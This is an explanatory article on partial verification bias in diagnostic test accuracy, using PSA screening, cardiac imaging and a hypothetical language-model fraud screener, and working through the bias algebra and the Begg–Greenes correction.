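# Partial verification bias: measuring accuracy when only escalated cases get gold-standard review

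## Measuring a test when only some results are checked

Partial verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a test. It arises when investigators compute accuracy only from cases that received a definitive check, and the test's own result influenced which cases were checked. Medical statisticians worked out the problem for diagnostic tests, but the same error can occur wherever a cheap reviewer sorts many cases and an expensive reviewer looks at only some of them.

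The usual medical example is the blood test for prostate cancer, which measures the concentration of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. To find out whether a man has cancer, a doctor has to do a biopsy, removing tissue samples for a pathologist to examine. Cronin and Vickers (2008) point out in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml). Doctors therefore learn little about whether the men below the threshold have cancer, so nobody can count the cancers that the test misses.

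Suppose a language model screens 20,000 posts a day for medical fraud on an online platform. It flags 1,000, and specialists review those and confirm fraud in 700. No specialist reviews the other 19,000. The platform can truthfully report that its specialists uphold 70% of the flags, but it can't calculate what share of the fraudulent posts the model catches, because it doesn't know how many are among the 19,000.

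Statisticians use the same terms for both situations. The *index test* is the test being evaluated, such as the PSA measurement or the model. The *gold standard*, or reference standard, is the check whose result is accepted as the truth, such as the biopsy or the specialist's reading. A case is *verified* once it has had that check. The index test *flags* the cases that test positive and *clears* the rest.

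### The two-by-two table

If every case is verified, we know each one's index test result and true status, so every case fits into one of four cells.

| True status | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | True positives | Misses (false negatives) |
| Negative | False positives | True negatives |

Four measures of accuracy come out of this table, and Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, define them in the standard way:

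- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the test flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + misses). Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the test clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). Its machine-learning name is precision.
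- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are truly negative: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + misses).

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated along the rows, as the share of cases with a given true status that the test classified correctly. The predictive values are calculated down the columns, as the share of cases with a given test result for which that result was correct. Most of the trouble with partial verification comes from this difference.

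For PSA, the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came unusually close to filling in all four cells. It followed healthy American men aged 55 or older for seven years, with a PSA test and a rectal examination every year. As in ordinary practice, its doctors recommended a biopsy whenever PSA exceeded 4.0 ng/ml or the examination was abnormal. At the end of the trial, they also recommended one to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) analysed the placebo group, in which 5,587 men had at least one biopsy and 1,225 of them had cancer. It reported a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% at a cutoff of 4.1 ng/ml. Those percentages imply roughly the following counts.

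| True status (biopsy) | PSA 4.1 or above | PSA below 4.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 251 | 974 | 1,225 |
| No cancer | 270 | 4,092 | 4,362 |
| Total | 521 | 5,066 | 5,587 |

The positive predictive value is 48% and the negative predictive value is 81%. The second figure is high, even though the test missed four cancers in five, because most of these men had no cancer. A doctor who told every one of them that he was healthy would have been right 78% of the time. This effect grows as the condition gets rarer. Kohn and colleagues decline to use overall accuracy (the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly) for the same reason. If one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate. A fraud model that never flags anything would also have high accuracy on a platform where fraud is rare. Sensitivity is the better measure when the concern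 is missed cases.

### The third row

Most studies cannot fill in the table. When only some cases are verified, it needs another row for those whose true status is unknown. Alonzo (2014) lays out the data this way in *Verification Bias*, with a real example from Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues (2005). They gave stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under strain, as the index test to 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain. The gold standard for coronary artery disease was angiography, in which doctors pass a catheter towards the heart and take X-rays of its arteries. Only 78 of the 487 had angiography. The letters are Alonzo's symbols for the table's cells.

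| True status (angiography) | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 43 (*s*₁) | 15 (*s*₀) |
| Not diseased | 7 (*r*₁) | 13 (*r*₀) |
| Unknown, no angiography | 30 (*u*₁) | 379 (*u*₀) |
| Total | 80 (*n*₁) | 407 (*n*₀) |

The column totals are complete because everyone had the ultrasound, but the row totals are unknown. An unknown number of the 379 unverified people in the right-hand column had diseased arteries, so the number of misses could in principle be anything from 15, if none of them did, to 394, if all of them did. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the row totals, so the data alone cannot determine either one.

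A complete-case analysis deletes the third row and treats the other two as though they included everybody. Its result is called the naive estimate. Here it would be based on 62.5% of the people with a positive ultrasound and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Overrepresenting positive results in this way usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

The unverified row is often by far the largest part of the table. In the Rotterdam arm of a European prostate screening trial, 15,582 of the 19,970 men screened (78%) had an initial PSA below 3 ng/ml and a normal rectal examination, and none of them had a biopsy at that point, according to MDedge's *Biopsy Is Discouraged in Men With PSA Less Than 3 ng/mL*.

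Partial verification bias can also be invisible in the published results. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. The gold standard was the surgeon's finding of an inflamed appendix, so all 1,366 children had undergone the operation. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it. Kohn and colleagues interpret these figures as mainly showing that a child almost has to have this pain to get an operation, rather than that the pain is worthless as a sign. Children whom the doctors examined and sent home never entered the data, but nothing would look obviously missing to a reader because all four cells of the published table are full.

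### Why cleared cases go unchecked

Cronin and Vickers observe that screening produces partial verification by design, because it tests healthy people for a disease without symptoms and sends only those with a positive result for further examination.

The gold standard is also usually unpleasant, risky or expensive, and sometimes it is impossible or unethical to perform. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of both. If a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer shows bright spots, a surgeon can take tissue from them, but if it shows none, the surgeon has no site to sample. Angiography is still the best method for finding a blood clot in the lung, but it can cause serious complications, and doctors now consider it unethical to perform one on a patient whose other results already make a clot unlikely.

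Some flagged cases also go unverified. In a prostate screening study cited by de Groot and colleagues, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, but 54 of those 145 never had one, for unrecorded reasons. In Alonzo's notation, *u*₁ is seldom zero, but it tends to be a far smaller share of its column than *u*₀ is of its own.

On the invented platform, the obstacle is the specialists' time. The platform runs the model so that specialists need not read 20,000 posts a day, and every hour they spend on cleared posts reduces the time saved. Unlike in medicine, though, a specialist can check any cleared post without hurting anyone, and there is always something to look at. The platform could therefore close the gap in its knowledge, at least for a sample of posts, if it were willing to spend the specialists' time.

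### Three ways for the truth to be missing

How much the third row biases the accuracy estimates depends on how cases came to be in it. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem and distinguish three mechanisms by what the probability of verification depends on. In the notation used here, *T* is the result of the index test, *X* is any other recorded information about the case (a patient's age and symptoms, or the history of the account behind a post), *D* is the true status, and *V* = 1 if the case was verified.

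**Missing completely at random.** Every case has the same chance of a check, whatever its test result, its record or its true status:

P(*V* = 1 | *T*, *X*, *D*) = P(*V* = 1).

A platform would achieve this by randomly selecting one post in twenty, flagged or not, and sending those to the specialists. The verified posts are then a representative sample of all posts. Arifin and Yusof (2022) explain in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* that there is no partial verification bias under this mechanism. The only drawback of the naive estimate is that it is less precise than an estimate based on checking every post.

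**Missing at random, given the recorded data.** The chance of a check may differ greatly from case to case, but the record accounts for all the difference:

P(*V* = 1 | *T*, *X*, *D*) = P(*V* = 1 | *T*, *X*).

The name misleads many people, because a test's accuracy can still be estimated when positive results are checked far more often than negative ones. Suppose that doctors took a biopsy from every man above the PSA threshold and from a randomly chosen tenth of the men below it. Men above the threshold would be ten times as likely to have a biopsy. But among the men below it, those with a biopsy would have cancer about as often as those without, so investigators could use the biopsy results to estimate how many of the others had cancer. The Begg–Greenes correction, the standard remedy, works this way. Some investigators now design their studies to allow this kind of estimate. In *Operational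 performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (2026), a study of screening children for rheumatic heart disease, every child who screened positive had the confirmatory heart scan, and so did a stratified random sample of those who screened negative.

Gold-standard results are **missing not at random** when the chance of a check depends on the true status even after accounting for everything on record. Alonzo calls this mechanism nonignorable. A doctor deciding on a biopsy does not yet know whether the man has cancer, but may have a clue that is not on record. For example, a man with a PSA of 3 mentions a pain that worries the doctor, who orders a biopsy but does not write the pain down. On the platform, a specialist who happens to scroll past a cleared post might notice that it looks fraudulent and open a review. In both examples, the cleared cases that get checked are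 more likely to be cancer or fraud than those that do not, and no one can tell this from the data.

The same decision to verify can fall under either of the last two headings, depending on whether the reason for it was recorded. If the doctor had entered the pain in the file, it would have been part of *X*, and the biopsy would have been missing at random for patients with the same entry. De Groot and colleagues therefore urge investigators to collect as much detail as they can about anything that might influence who gets verified. They also warn that the data cannot show whether the record is complete enough, because testing this would require the information that nobody collected. Anyone who assumes that statuses are missing at random has to defend the assumption from knowledge of how the checking was done.

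### Names for the bias, and a neighbour

The literature is hard to search because the bias has many names. Alonzo traces "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), who investigated in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* why so many tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. "Verification bias" comes from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, who published their correction for it in 1983. Other writers say "referral bias" or "ascertainment bias". Kohn and colleagues add "partial" to distinguish it from differential verification bias, in which cleared cases are also checked, but by a different method from flagged cases.

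The problem was still common after it was named. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several surveys of published studies. Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein later found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. These surveys are old, and they covered different kinds of study, so the percentages do not form a trend.

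Spectrum bias, the other problem in Ransohoff and Feinstein's title, comes from the mix of patients in a study and can occur even when every patient is verified. A test looks more sensitive if the sick people in the study are very sick, and less sensitive if their disease is mild or early. The prostate trial, for example, admitted only men whose PSA was 3.0 ng/ml or lower at the start, which probably excluded many of the cancers that a cutoff of 4.1 would have caught most easily. The sensitivity of 20.5% therefore applies to men like those in the trial, and could well be higher among all men of that age.

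## How selective checking raises apparent sensitivity

The error in a naive estimate depends on the share of flagged cases that get the gold-standard check, *v*₁, and the share of cleared cases that get it, *v*₀. If we assume for now that only the index test's result affects who gets checked, we can derive the exact size of the bias with a little algebra.

Sensitivity compares true positives with misses. The true positives are all flagged cases, so a fraction *v*₁ of them end up in the verified data. The misses are all cleared cases, so a fraction *v*₀ of them do. The naive estimate is therefore

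naive sensitivity = *v*₁ × true positives ÷ (*v*₁ × true positives + *v*₀ × misses).

The relationship is simpler in odds. The odds of a proportion *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a sensitivity of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, or four true positives for every miss. With every case verified, the odds are true positives ÷ misses. With selective checking, they become (*v*₁ × true positives) ÷ (*v*₀ × misses), so

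odds of naive sensitivity = odds of true sensitivity × (*v*₁/*v*₀).

Specificity compares true negatives, which are cleared cases, with false positives, which are flagged cases. The ratio therefore works in the opposite direction:

odds of naive specificity = odds of true specificity ÷ (*v*₁/*v*₀).

The bias depends on the ratio of the verification rates for flagged and cleared cases, not on the total amount of checking. A study that verifies 5% of flagged cases and 5% of cleared ones has imprecise estimates but no bias. Verifying every flagged case and half of the cleared ones doubles the apparent odds of sensitivity.

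### A worked example

Alonzo illustrates the bias with 1,000 imaginary people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Investigators verify everyone who tests positive and 10% of those who test negative.

| True status | Flagged, all verified | Cleared | Cleared and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Not diseased | 90 | 810 | 81 |
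| Total | 170 | 830 | 83 |

The naive sensitivity is 80 ÷ 82, or 98%, and the naive specificity is 81 ÷ 171, or 47%. The odds formula gives the same answers. The ratio *v*₁/*v*₀ is 10, so the odds of sensitivity rise from 4 to 40 and the odds of specificity fall from 9 to 0.9. Eighteen of the 20 missed cases were not verified, so the naive calculation leaves them out. The disease also looks about three times as common as it is, because 82 of the 253 verified people (32%) have it, compared with 10% of the whole group.

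The next table shows how the naive figures for the same test change as investigators check fewer cleared cases but still verify every flagged case.

| Share of cleared cases verified | Naive sensitivity | Naive specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% |
| 10% | 98% | 47% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

Selective checking raises the apparent sensitivity of weak tests the most. With a ratio of 10, a true sensitivity of 20% appears as 71%, 50% as 91%, and 95% as 99.5%. The gap between the weakest and strongest of these tests shrinks from 75 percentage points to 28, which makes it harder to tell a good test from a bad one.

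Ratios this large occur in practice. In the heart ultrasound study, *v*₁ was 62.5% and *v*₀ was 6.9%, a ratio of about 9. Alonzo calculates a naive sensitivity of 74% and a naive specificity of 65%. Removing the ratio's effect, which is essentially what the Begg–Greenes correction does, lowers sensitivity to 24% and raises specificity to 94%.

The naive sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 65% could not both have been true, whichever unverified patients had the disease. Seven verified patients were false positives, and the 30 flagged patients without an angiogram could have raised that total to at most 37. With 37 false positives, a specificity of 65% would allow only about 69 true negatives, so more than 320 of the 379 unverified cleared patients would need to have had the disease. With fewer false positives, that number would be even higher. In every case, the ultrasound would have missed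 so many diseased patients that its sensitivity would have been below 20%.

The ratio of *v*₁ to *v*₀ can be much smaller. *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* studied hospital patients whose doctors had ordered a test for traces of blood in the stool. The gold standard was endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera. In this study, *v*₁ was 71% and *v*₀ was 29%, a ratio of 2.4. That would still make a true sensitivity of 40% look like 62%.

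### If nobody checks the cleared cases

The last row of the table does not depend on how good the test is, so even a coin toss would get the same naive sensitivity and specificity. If *v*₀ is zero, only cases that the test flagged are verified. Every verified positive case then counts as a true positive, which makes the naive sensitivity 100%, and every verified negative case counts as a false positive, which makes the naive specificity 0%.

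On the invented fraud platform, for example, specialists reviewed 1,000 posts. The model had flagged all 700 of the fraudulent ones, but also all 300 of the legitimate ones. Anyone who calculated the specificity would notice the problem, because it is 0%. But a team worried about missed fraud might calculate only the recall and get the 100% it was hoping for.

Most researchers whose studies come close to this limit know that something is wrong. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* calculated the sensitivity of PSA in a study where men with levels below 3 ng/ml had no biopsy. It acknowledges that its sensitivities are too high because some of those men will have had undiagnosed cancer.

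### Why precision is unaffected, and why it reveals nothing about misses

Positive predictive value, or precision, uses only flagged cases. Selective checking keeps the same fraction *v*₁ of the true positives and of the false positives, so the fraction cancels:

(*v*₁ × true positives) ÷ (*v*₁ × true positives + *v*₁ × false positives) = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

Negative predictive value uses only cleared cases, and *v*₀ cancels in the same way. In Alonzo's example the positive predictive value is 47% and the negative predictive value is 98%, both in the full data and among the verified cases. (If *v*₀ is zero, there are no verified cleared cases from which to calculate a negative predictive value.)

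De Groot and colleagues caution that this holds only when the test result alone determines who gets checked. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, the predictive values can be biased too. Suppose that 100 of Alonzo's 170 flagged people have symptoms and 70 of those are diseased, as are 10 of the 70 without symptoms. If doctors verify everyone with symptoms and one in ten of those without, they will find disease in about 71 of 107 people. The naive positive predictive value is then 66% instead of 47%. The platform would make the same mistake if its specialists reviewed only the highest-scoring flags and it then reported their rate of agreement as if it applied to all flags.

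Even an accurate precision says nothing about how many cases the test missed, because misses do not appear in its formula. The platform's precision of 70% is compatible with very different amounts of undetected fraud:

| Fraudulent posts among the 19,000 cleared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 70% | 90% |
| 700 | 70% | 50% |
| 2,800 | 70% | 20% |

Changing a test's cutoff often moves precision and recall in opposite directions. Thompson, Ankerst and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, report that raising the PSA cutoff from 1.1 to 4.1 ng/ml in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial lowered sensitivity (recall) from 83.4% to 20.5% and raised specificity from 38.9% to 93.8%. Combined with the numbers of men with and without cancer, those figures imply that the positive predictive value (precision) rose from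 about 28% to 48%. To a doctor who saw biopsy results only for flagged men, the test would have seemed to improve, even though the share of cancers it missed rose from about one in six to about four in five.

### Tests that give a score

A PSA test gives a concentration, and many machine-learning classifiers give a score, rather than a yes or no. Investigators usually evaluate such tests with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test.

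If investigators verify cases with high scores more often than those with low scores, both the sensitivity and the false positive rate look too high at each cutoff. Every point on the ROC curve therefore moves up and to the right. Alonzo explains that this can pull the curve down and make the area under it too small, or it can make the area too large, depending on how investigators choose cases to verify and how accurate the test is.

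A yes-or-no test has only one point on its ROC curve, so the area under the curve is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In Alonzo's example, selective checking reduces that area from 0.85 to 0.72.

The prostate trial gives the opposite result. A reader's response to BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005) lists the trial's counts of men with and without cancer in five bands of PSA. If doctors had biopsied every man in those data with a PSA above 4.0 and a random tenth of the rest, the naive sensitivity at the cutoff of 4.1 would have been 72% instead of 20.5%, and the naive false positive rate would have been 40% instead of 6%. The area calculated from the five bands would have risen from 0.64 to 0.67. The results differ because PSA has very low sensitivity and very high specificity at the 4.1 cutoff. Selective checking makes the two appear closer together,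 which raises their average. In Alonzo's test they were already fairly close, and selective checking makes them appear further apart.

An AUC computed from selectively verified cases could be too high or too low, and a plausible value is no evidence that the sensitivity at any particular cutoff is right.

### When the bias runs the other way

If investigators check cleared cases more often than flagged ones, *v*₁/*v*₀ is below 1, and the naive sensitivity is too low. For example, specialists on a platform that removes flagged posts automatically might check one in twenty of the removed posts but one in ten of the posts that stay up, because users see those. The ratio would be one half, and a model with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 95%.

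Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* says that the size and direction of the effect are generally difficult to predict, and that a test can look either more or less accurate than it is. The formula predicts both exactly, but only when checking depends on the test result alone. In practice, doctors also consider symptoms, history and other tests, so the measured sensitivity depends on how often they check diseased people among those the test flagged and among those it cleared. If they are good at picking out the diseased people among those the test cleared, the overestimate will be smaller than *v*₁/*v*₀ suggests.

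Selection can also happen before the index test. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) reports lower accuracy estimates in studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the index test than in studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. The paper speculates that patients who almost certainly have the disease skip the index test, and that patients who almost certainly don't have it are never referred for one. The studies would then be missing the easiest cases to classify, both with and without the disease.

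### Studies that verified most of the cleared cases

The algebra shows the effect of selective checking under its assumptions. To see whether real tests look less sensitive once most of the selection is removed, investigators have to persuade people with negative results to have the gold-standard test as well.

In *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998), Froelicher, Lehmann and colleagues did this for the exercise electrocardiogram. The patient exercises while electrodes record the heart's electrical activity, and a doctor checks one part of the trace (the ST segment) for signs that the heart muscle is short of blood. The gold standard was again angiography. They enrolled 814 consecutive patients with angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, at 12 hospitals for American veterans. All the patients had agreed to both tests,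 so they were due an angiogram even if their exercise test was normal.

When doctors read the traces by eye, the exercise test had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 85%. About half of the patients, some 400, had coronary disease, and the test missed roughly 220 of them. Froelicher and colleagues note that the sensitivity was lower, and the specificity higher, than in previous studies. The odds formula predicts both differences. If earlier investigators had sent patients with abnormal results for angiography three times as often as the others, a test with these true values would have appeared 71% sensitive and 65% specific.

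Factors other than verification bias could also explain the difference. Doctors who required a more marked change in the trace before calling it abnormal would get a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity. Patients with milder disease would also lower the sensitivity. A comparison with a pilot group gave the investigators some direct evidence that they had reduced the bias, but they had not eliminated it. A quarter of the patients had been tested before, and the earlier results could have influenced whether they were still candidates for the study. The study also left out patients who refused an angiogram. Even so, it is good evidence that the exercise test misses a large share of coronary disease in patients like these. Froelicher, Fearon and colleagues later concluded more broadly, in *Lessons learned from studies of the standard exercise ECG test*, that how patients are selected is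 key to judging any study of a test for coronary disease.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevented prostate cancer. It ran from 1993 to 2003 at 221 American centres and compared finasteride with a placebo in 18,882 men. Its investigators needed the final biopsies to count all the cancers in each group. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men in the placebo group who were found to have cancer had a normal PSA and a normal rectal examination throughout the trial.

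The trial did not verify everyone. Thompson and colleagues started their analysis from 8,575 men in the placebo group, of whom only 5,587 (65.2%) had a biopsy. *Finasteride Concentrations and Prostate Cancer Risk* reports that the trial's designers had planned on a known outcome for 60% of the men and obtained one for 63% of the placebo group. Refusal was the main reason for a missing outcome. The percentages in *A tale of two trials* suggest that about three times as many men declined the final biopsy as died or as dropped out of contact.

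Some selection by test result also remained. The reader who tabulated the PSA bands points out that the men who had a biopsy were more likely to have a PSA above 4.0, an abnormal rectal examination and a family history of prostate cancer. The PSA difference means that *v*₁ was still higher than *v*₀, so the sensitivity of 20.5% may be slightly too high. Even if all 2,988 men without a biopsy had a PSA of 4.0 or lower, and had cancer as often as the biopsied men with similar PSA levels, the sensitivity would fall only to about 14%. If the unbiopsied men had cancer less often, as their family histories suggest, it would be closer to 20%.

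The biopsies were also fallible, because a needle can miss a small tumour. *Associations Between Polymorphisms in Genes Related to Oxidative Stress and DNA Repair* reports that doctors took at least six tissue samples from each man, and that pathologists at both the local hospital and a central laboratory read them. The study of PSA and body mass index cites work on cadavers in which even 12 samples found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, although they found about 80% of the clinically significant ones.

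That difference between all cancers and significant ones affects how to interpret the 20.5%. Another reader responding to the BMJ article objects to counting every cancer in a man with a low PSA as a false negative. He argues that at least half of prostate cancers would never cause symptoms or threaten life, and that screening does no harm by leaving those alone. The trial's data partly support him. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for any cancer but 0.83 for the most aggressive ones, which had a Gleason grade of 8 or more (the pathologist's score of how abnormal the tumour looks). PSA is therefore better at finding dangerous cancers than you would expect from its overall sensitivity. Making that comparison required biopsies of men with low PSA.

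### Why surveys of published studies barely detect the bias

Two large surveys found no consistent difference in reported accuracy between studies with partial verification and other studies of the same test, although these examples suggest that partial verification would clearly raise it.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the whole two-by-two table into one number:

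diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) ÷ (false positives × misses).

A higher diagnostic odds ratio means a more accurate test. Lijmer and colleagues compared studies with a particular design flaw to studies of the same test without it. Each comparison gives a relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is above 1 if the flawed studies report higher accuracy. This ratio was 3.0 for studies that compared people already known to be ill with a separate healthy group, and 2.2 for studies that used different gold standards for positive and negative results (differential verification). Partial verification had no effect on average.

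Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They classified 34 of them as having partial verification and estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.7. The interval is compatible with no effect or with a moderate effect in either direction.

The choice of measure largely explains this. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of sensitivity multiplied by the odds of specificity. Selective checking multiplies the first by *v*₁/*v*₀ and divides the second by the same amount, so the product does not change. In Alonzo's example, the ratio is 36 with either full or partial verification, even though partial verification raises sensitivity from 80% to 98% and lowers specificity from 90% to 47%. Rutjes and colleagues give this explanation themselves and recommend that future surveys examine sensitivity and specificity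 separately.

Studies of the stool blood test show the same cancellation in real data. O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Verification bias*, describe a meta-analysis by Rosman and Korsten, who pooled studies of the test's accuracy for colorectal cancer. Studies with verification bias had a pooled sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 88%. Studies without it had a sensitivity of 36% and a specificity of 96%. The apparent sensitivity was almost twice as high in the biased studies. The corresponding diagnostic odds ratios are about 17 and 14, a relative value of only 1.3. A survey like that of Rutjes and colleagues could easily fail to distinguish this from chance, although it is the difference between a test that finds most cancers and one that misses most of them. (The two sets of studies also involved different patients, so verification may not account for the whole gap.)

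The measure is probably not the only reason, because a later analysis of 705 studies modeled sensitivity and specificity separately and still found no statistically significant average effect of partial verification. The effects of the design flaws it examined varied considerably from one meta-analysis to another, as one would expect if *v*₁/*v*₀ is close to 1 in some studies and close to 10 in others. Both kinds of study are labeled "partial verification", and averaging them dilutes the large effects.

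Misclassification may dilute the average further, because if some studies counted as completely verified had hidden partial verification, biased studies were being compared with other biased studies. Rutjes and colleagues counted 93% of their studies as having complete verification. But a dataset can look completely verified if patients who never had the gold standard were left out, as in the appendicitis study. They note that researchers who collect data retrospectively may find it hard to identify patients who had the index test but no verification. Retrospective studies had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.6, although selective checking by test result alone would not produce that increase.

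Reviews that looked for evidence about each source of bias, instead of estimating one average across many tests, reached a firmer conclusion. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) listed partial verification among the better-documented biases but noted that evidence about the size of such effects was limited. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* later found consistent evidence that partial verification affects estimates, and found that the biases it reviewed generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

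Researchers have become more aware of verification bias, at least in some fields. Cronin and Vickers cite a review of 112 studies in which the share that dealt with it rose from 29% in 1978–1981 to 62% in 1990–1993. Another review covered 25 studies of cancer tests published between 1990 and 2003, and only 10 of them mentioned it as a possible source of error.

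## The Begg–Greenes correction

When the test result alone determines which cases are verified, selective verification distorts sensitivity and specificity but leaves the predictive values correct. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes based their 1983 correction on this fact. For each test result, investigators measure the disease rate among verified cases and assume the same rate applies to unverified cases.

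### Rebuilding the table

The correction takes four steps. The example here is the emergency-room study of stress echocardiography (the heart ultrasound) by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, in which 78 of 487 patients had an angiogram.

1. Calculate the disease rate among verified patients for each test result. Angiography found disease in 43 of the 50 verified patients with a positive ultrasound (86%) and in 15 of the 28 with a negative one (54%).
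2. Apply each rate to everyone with that result. This gives 86% of 80, or 68.8 diseased patients with a positive ultrasound, and 54% of 407, or 218.0 with a negative one.
3. Fill in the rest of the table by subtraction.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

| Estimated true status | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 68.8 | 218.0 | 286.8 |
| Not diseased | 11.2 | 189.0 | 200.2 |
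| Total | 80 | 407 | 487 |

The corrected sensitivity is 68.8 ÷ 286.8, or 24.0%, compared with a naive estimate of 74.1%. The corrected specificity is 189.0 ÷ 200.2, or 94.4%, compared with 65.0%.

The completed table looks as though 487 people had an angiogram. If investigators put its counts into the usual confidence interval formula, they will get an interval that is much too narrow, because the disease rates still come from 78 people. Alonzo notes that investigators can instead use the delta method, which calculates how the sampling error in each rate carries through to the final estimate. They can also bootstrap, drawing many random samples of patients from the data with replacement and repeating the whole correction on each one.

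### Where the assumption enters

The same calculation follows from Bayes' rule. As before, *T* is the test result (1 for flagged, 0 for cleared), *D* is the true status (1 for diseased) and *V* = 1 if the case was verified. Let *q* be the share of cases that the test flags, *p*₁ the disease rate among all flagged cases and *p*₀ the disease rate among all cleared cases. Sensitivity is P(*T* = 1 | *D* = 1), and Bayes' rule lets us write it as

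sensitivity = *p*₁*q* ÷ [*p*₁*q* + *p*₀(1 − *q*)].

The share *q* is easy to estimate because everyone had the test. The disease rates *p*₁ and *p*₀ are harder, because the data contain the true status of verified cases only. Both rates are values of P(*D* = 1 | *T*), one for each test result, and the correction assumes that

P(*D* = 1 | *T*) = P(*D* = 1 | *T*, *V* = 1).

This is the missing-at-random assumption, with the test result as the only recorded information. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on disease once we know the test result, then verified and unverified cases with the same result have the same disease rate. Putting the counts into Bayes' rule gives the Begg–Greenes formulas, where *s* stands for verified diseased cases, *r* for verified healthy ones and *n* for all cases, and the subscript is the test result:

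sensitivity = [*s*₁*n*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁)] ÷ [*s*₁*n*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁) + *s*₀*n*₀ ÷ (*s*₀ + *r*₀)]

specificity = [*r*₀*n*₀ ÷ (*s*₀ + *r*₀)] ÷ [*r*₀*n*₀ ÷ (*s*₀ + *r*₀) + *r*₁*n*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁)].

Alonzo notes that these are maximum likelihood estimates, meaning no other values of sensitivity and specificity would make the observed data more probable under the assumption. The formulas need at least one verified case with each test result. If nobody checks any cleared cases, *s*₀ + *r*₀ is zero and there is no disease rate to apply to them.

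### Whether 24% is believable

The corrected figures imply that 54% of the patients with a normal ultrasound had coronary disease. That rate comes from 28 people and determines the estimated status of 379 others.

Sampling error is part of the problem. A 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 28 runs from about 36% to 70%, which would put the sensitivity between 19% and 32%. But this calculation treats the 28 as a random sample of the patients with a normal ultrasound, and they almost certainly weren't. Doctors sent only 7% of those patients for an invasive procedure, and presumably chose the ones whose symptoms or history worried them. Disease would then have been less common among the other 379. If 10% of them had it, the sensitivity would be 57%. If only 9 of the 379 had it, the sensitivity would be 74%, the same as the naive estimate, although the specificity would be 97% instead of the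 naive 65%.

Other studies of stress echocardiography make 24% look low, but they measured different things. Bedetti, Pasanisi and colleagues (2005), in *Stress echo in chest pain unit*, followed 552 emergency-room patients with chest pain and recorded only 6 cardiac events among the 502 with a negative result. It's hard to believe that half of those 502 had dangerous disease, but a person can have a badly narrowed artery for years without an event. *Real-world performance and accuracy of stress echocardiography* followed 5,131 patients from 31 British hospitals through their health records and reported a sensitivity of 95.4%. Its cardiac outcomes included a narrowed artery on angiography and drug treatment for poor blood flow to the heart, both more likely after a positive ultrasound. A patient with silent disease and a negative result would usually have counted as healthy. The study therefore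 has its own verification problem, and its sensitivity estimate is probably too high.

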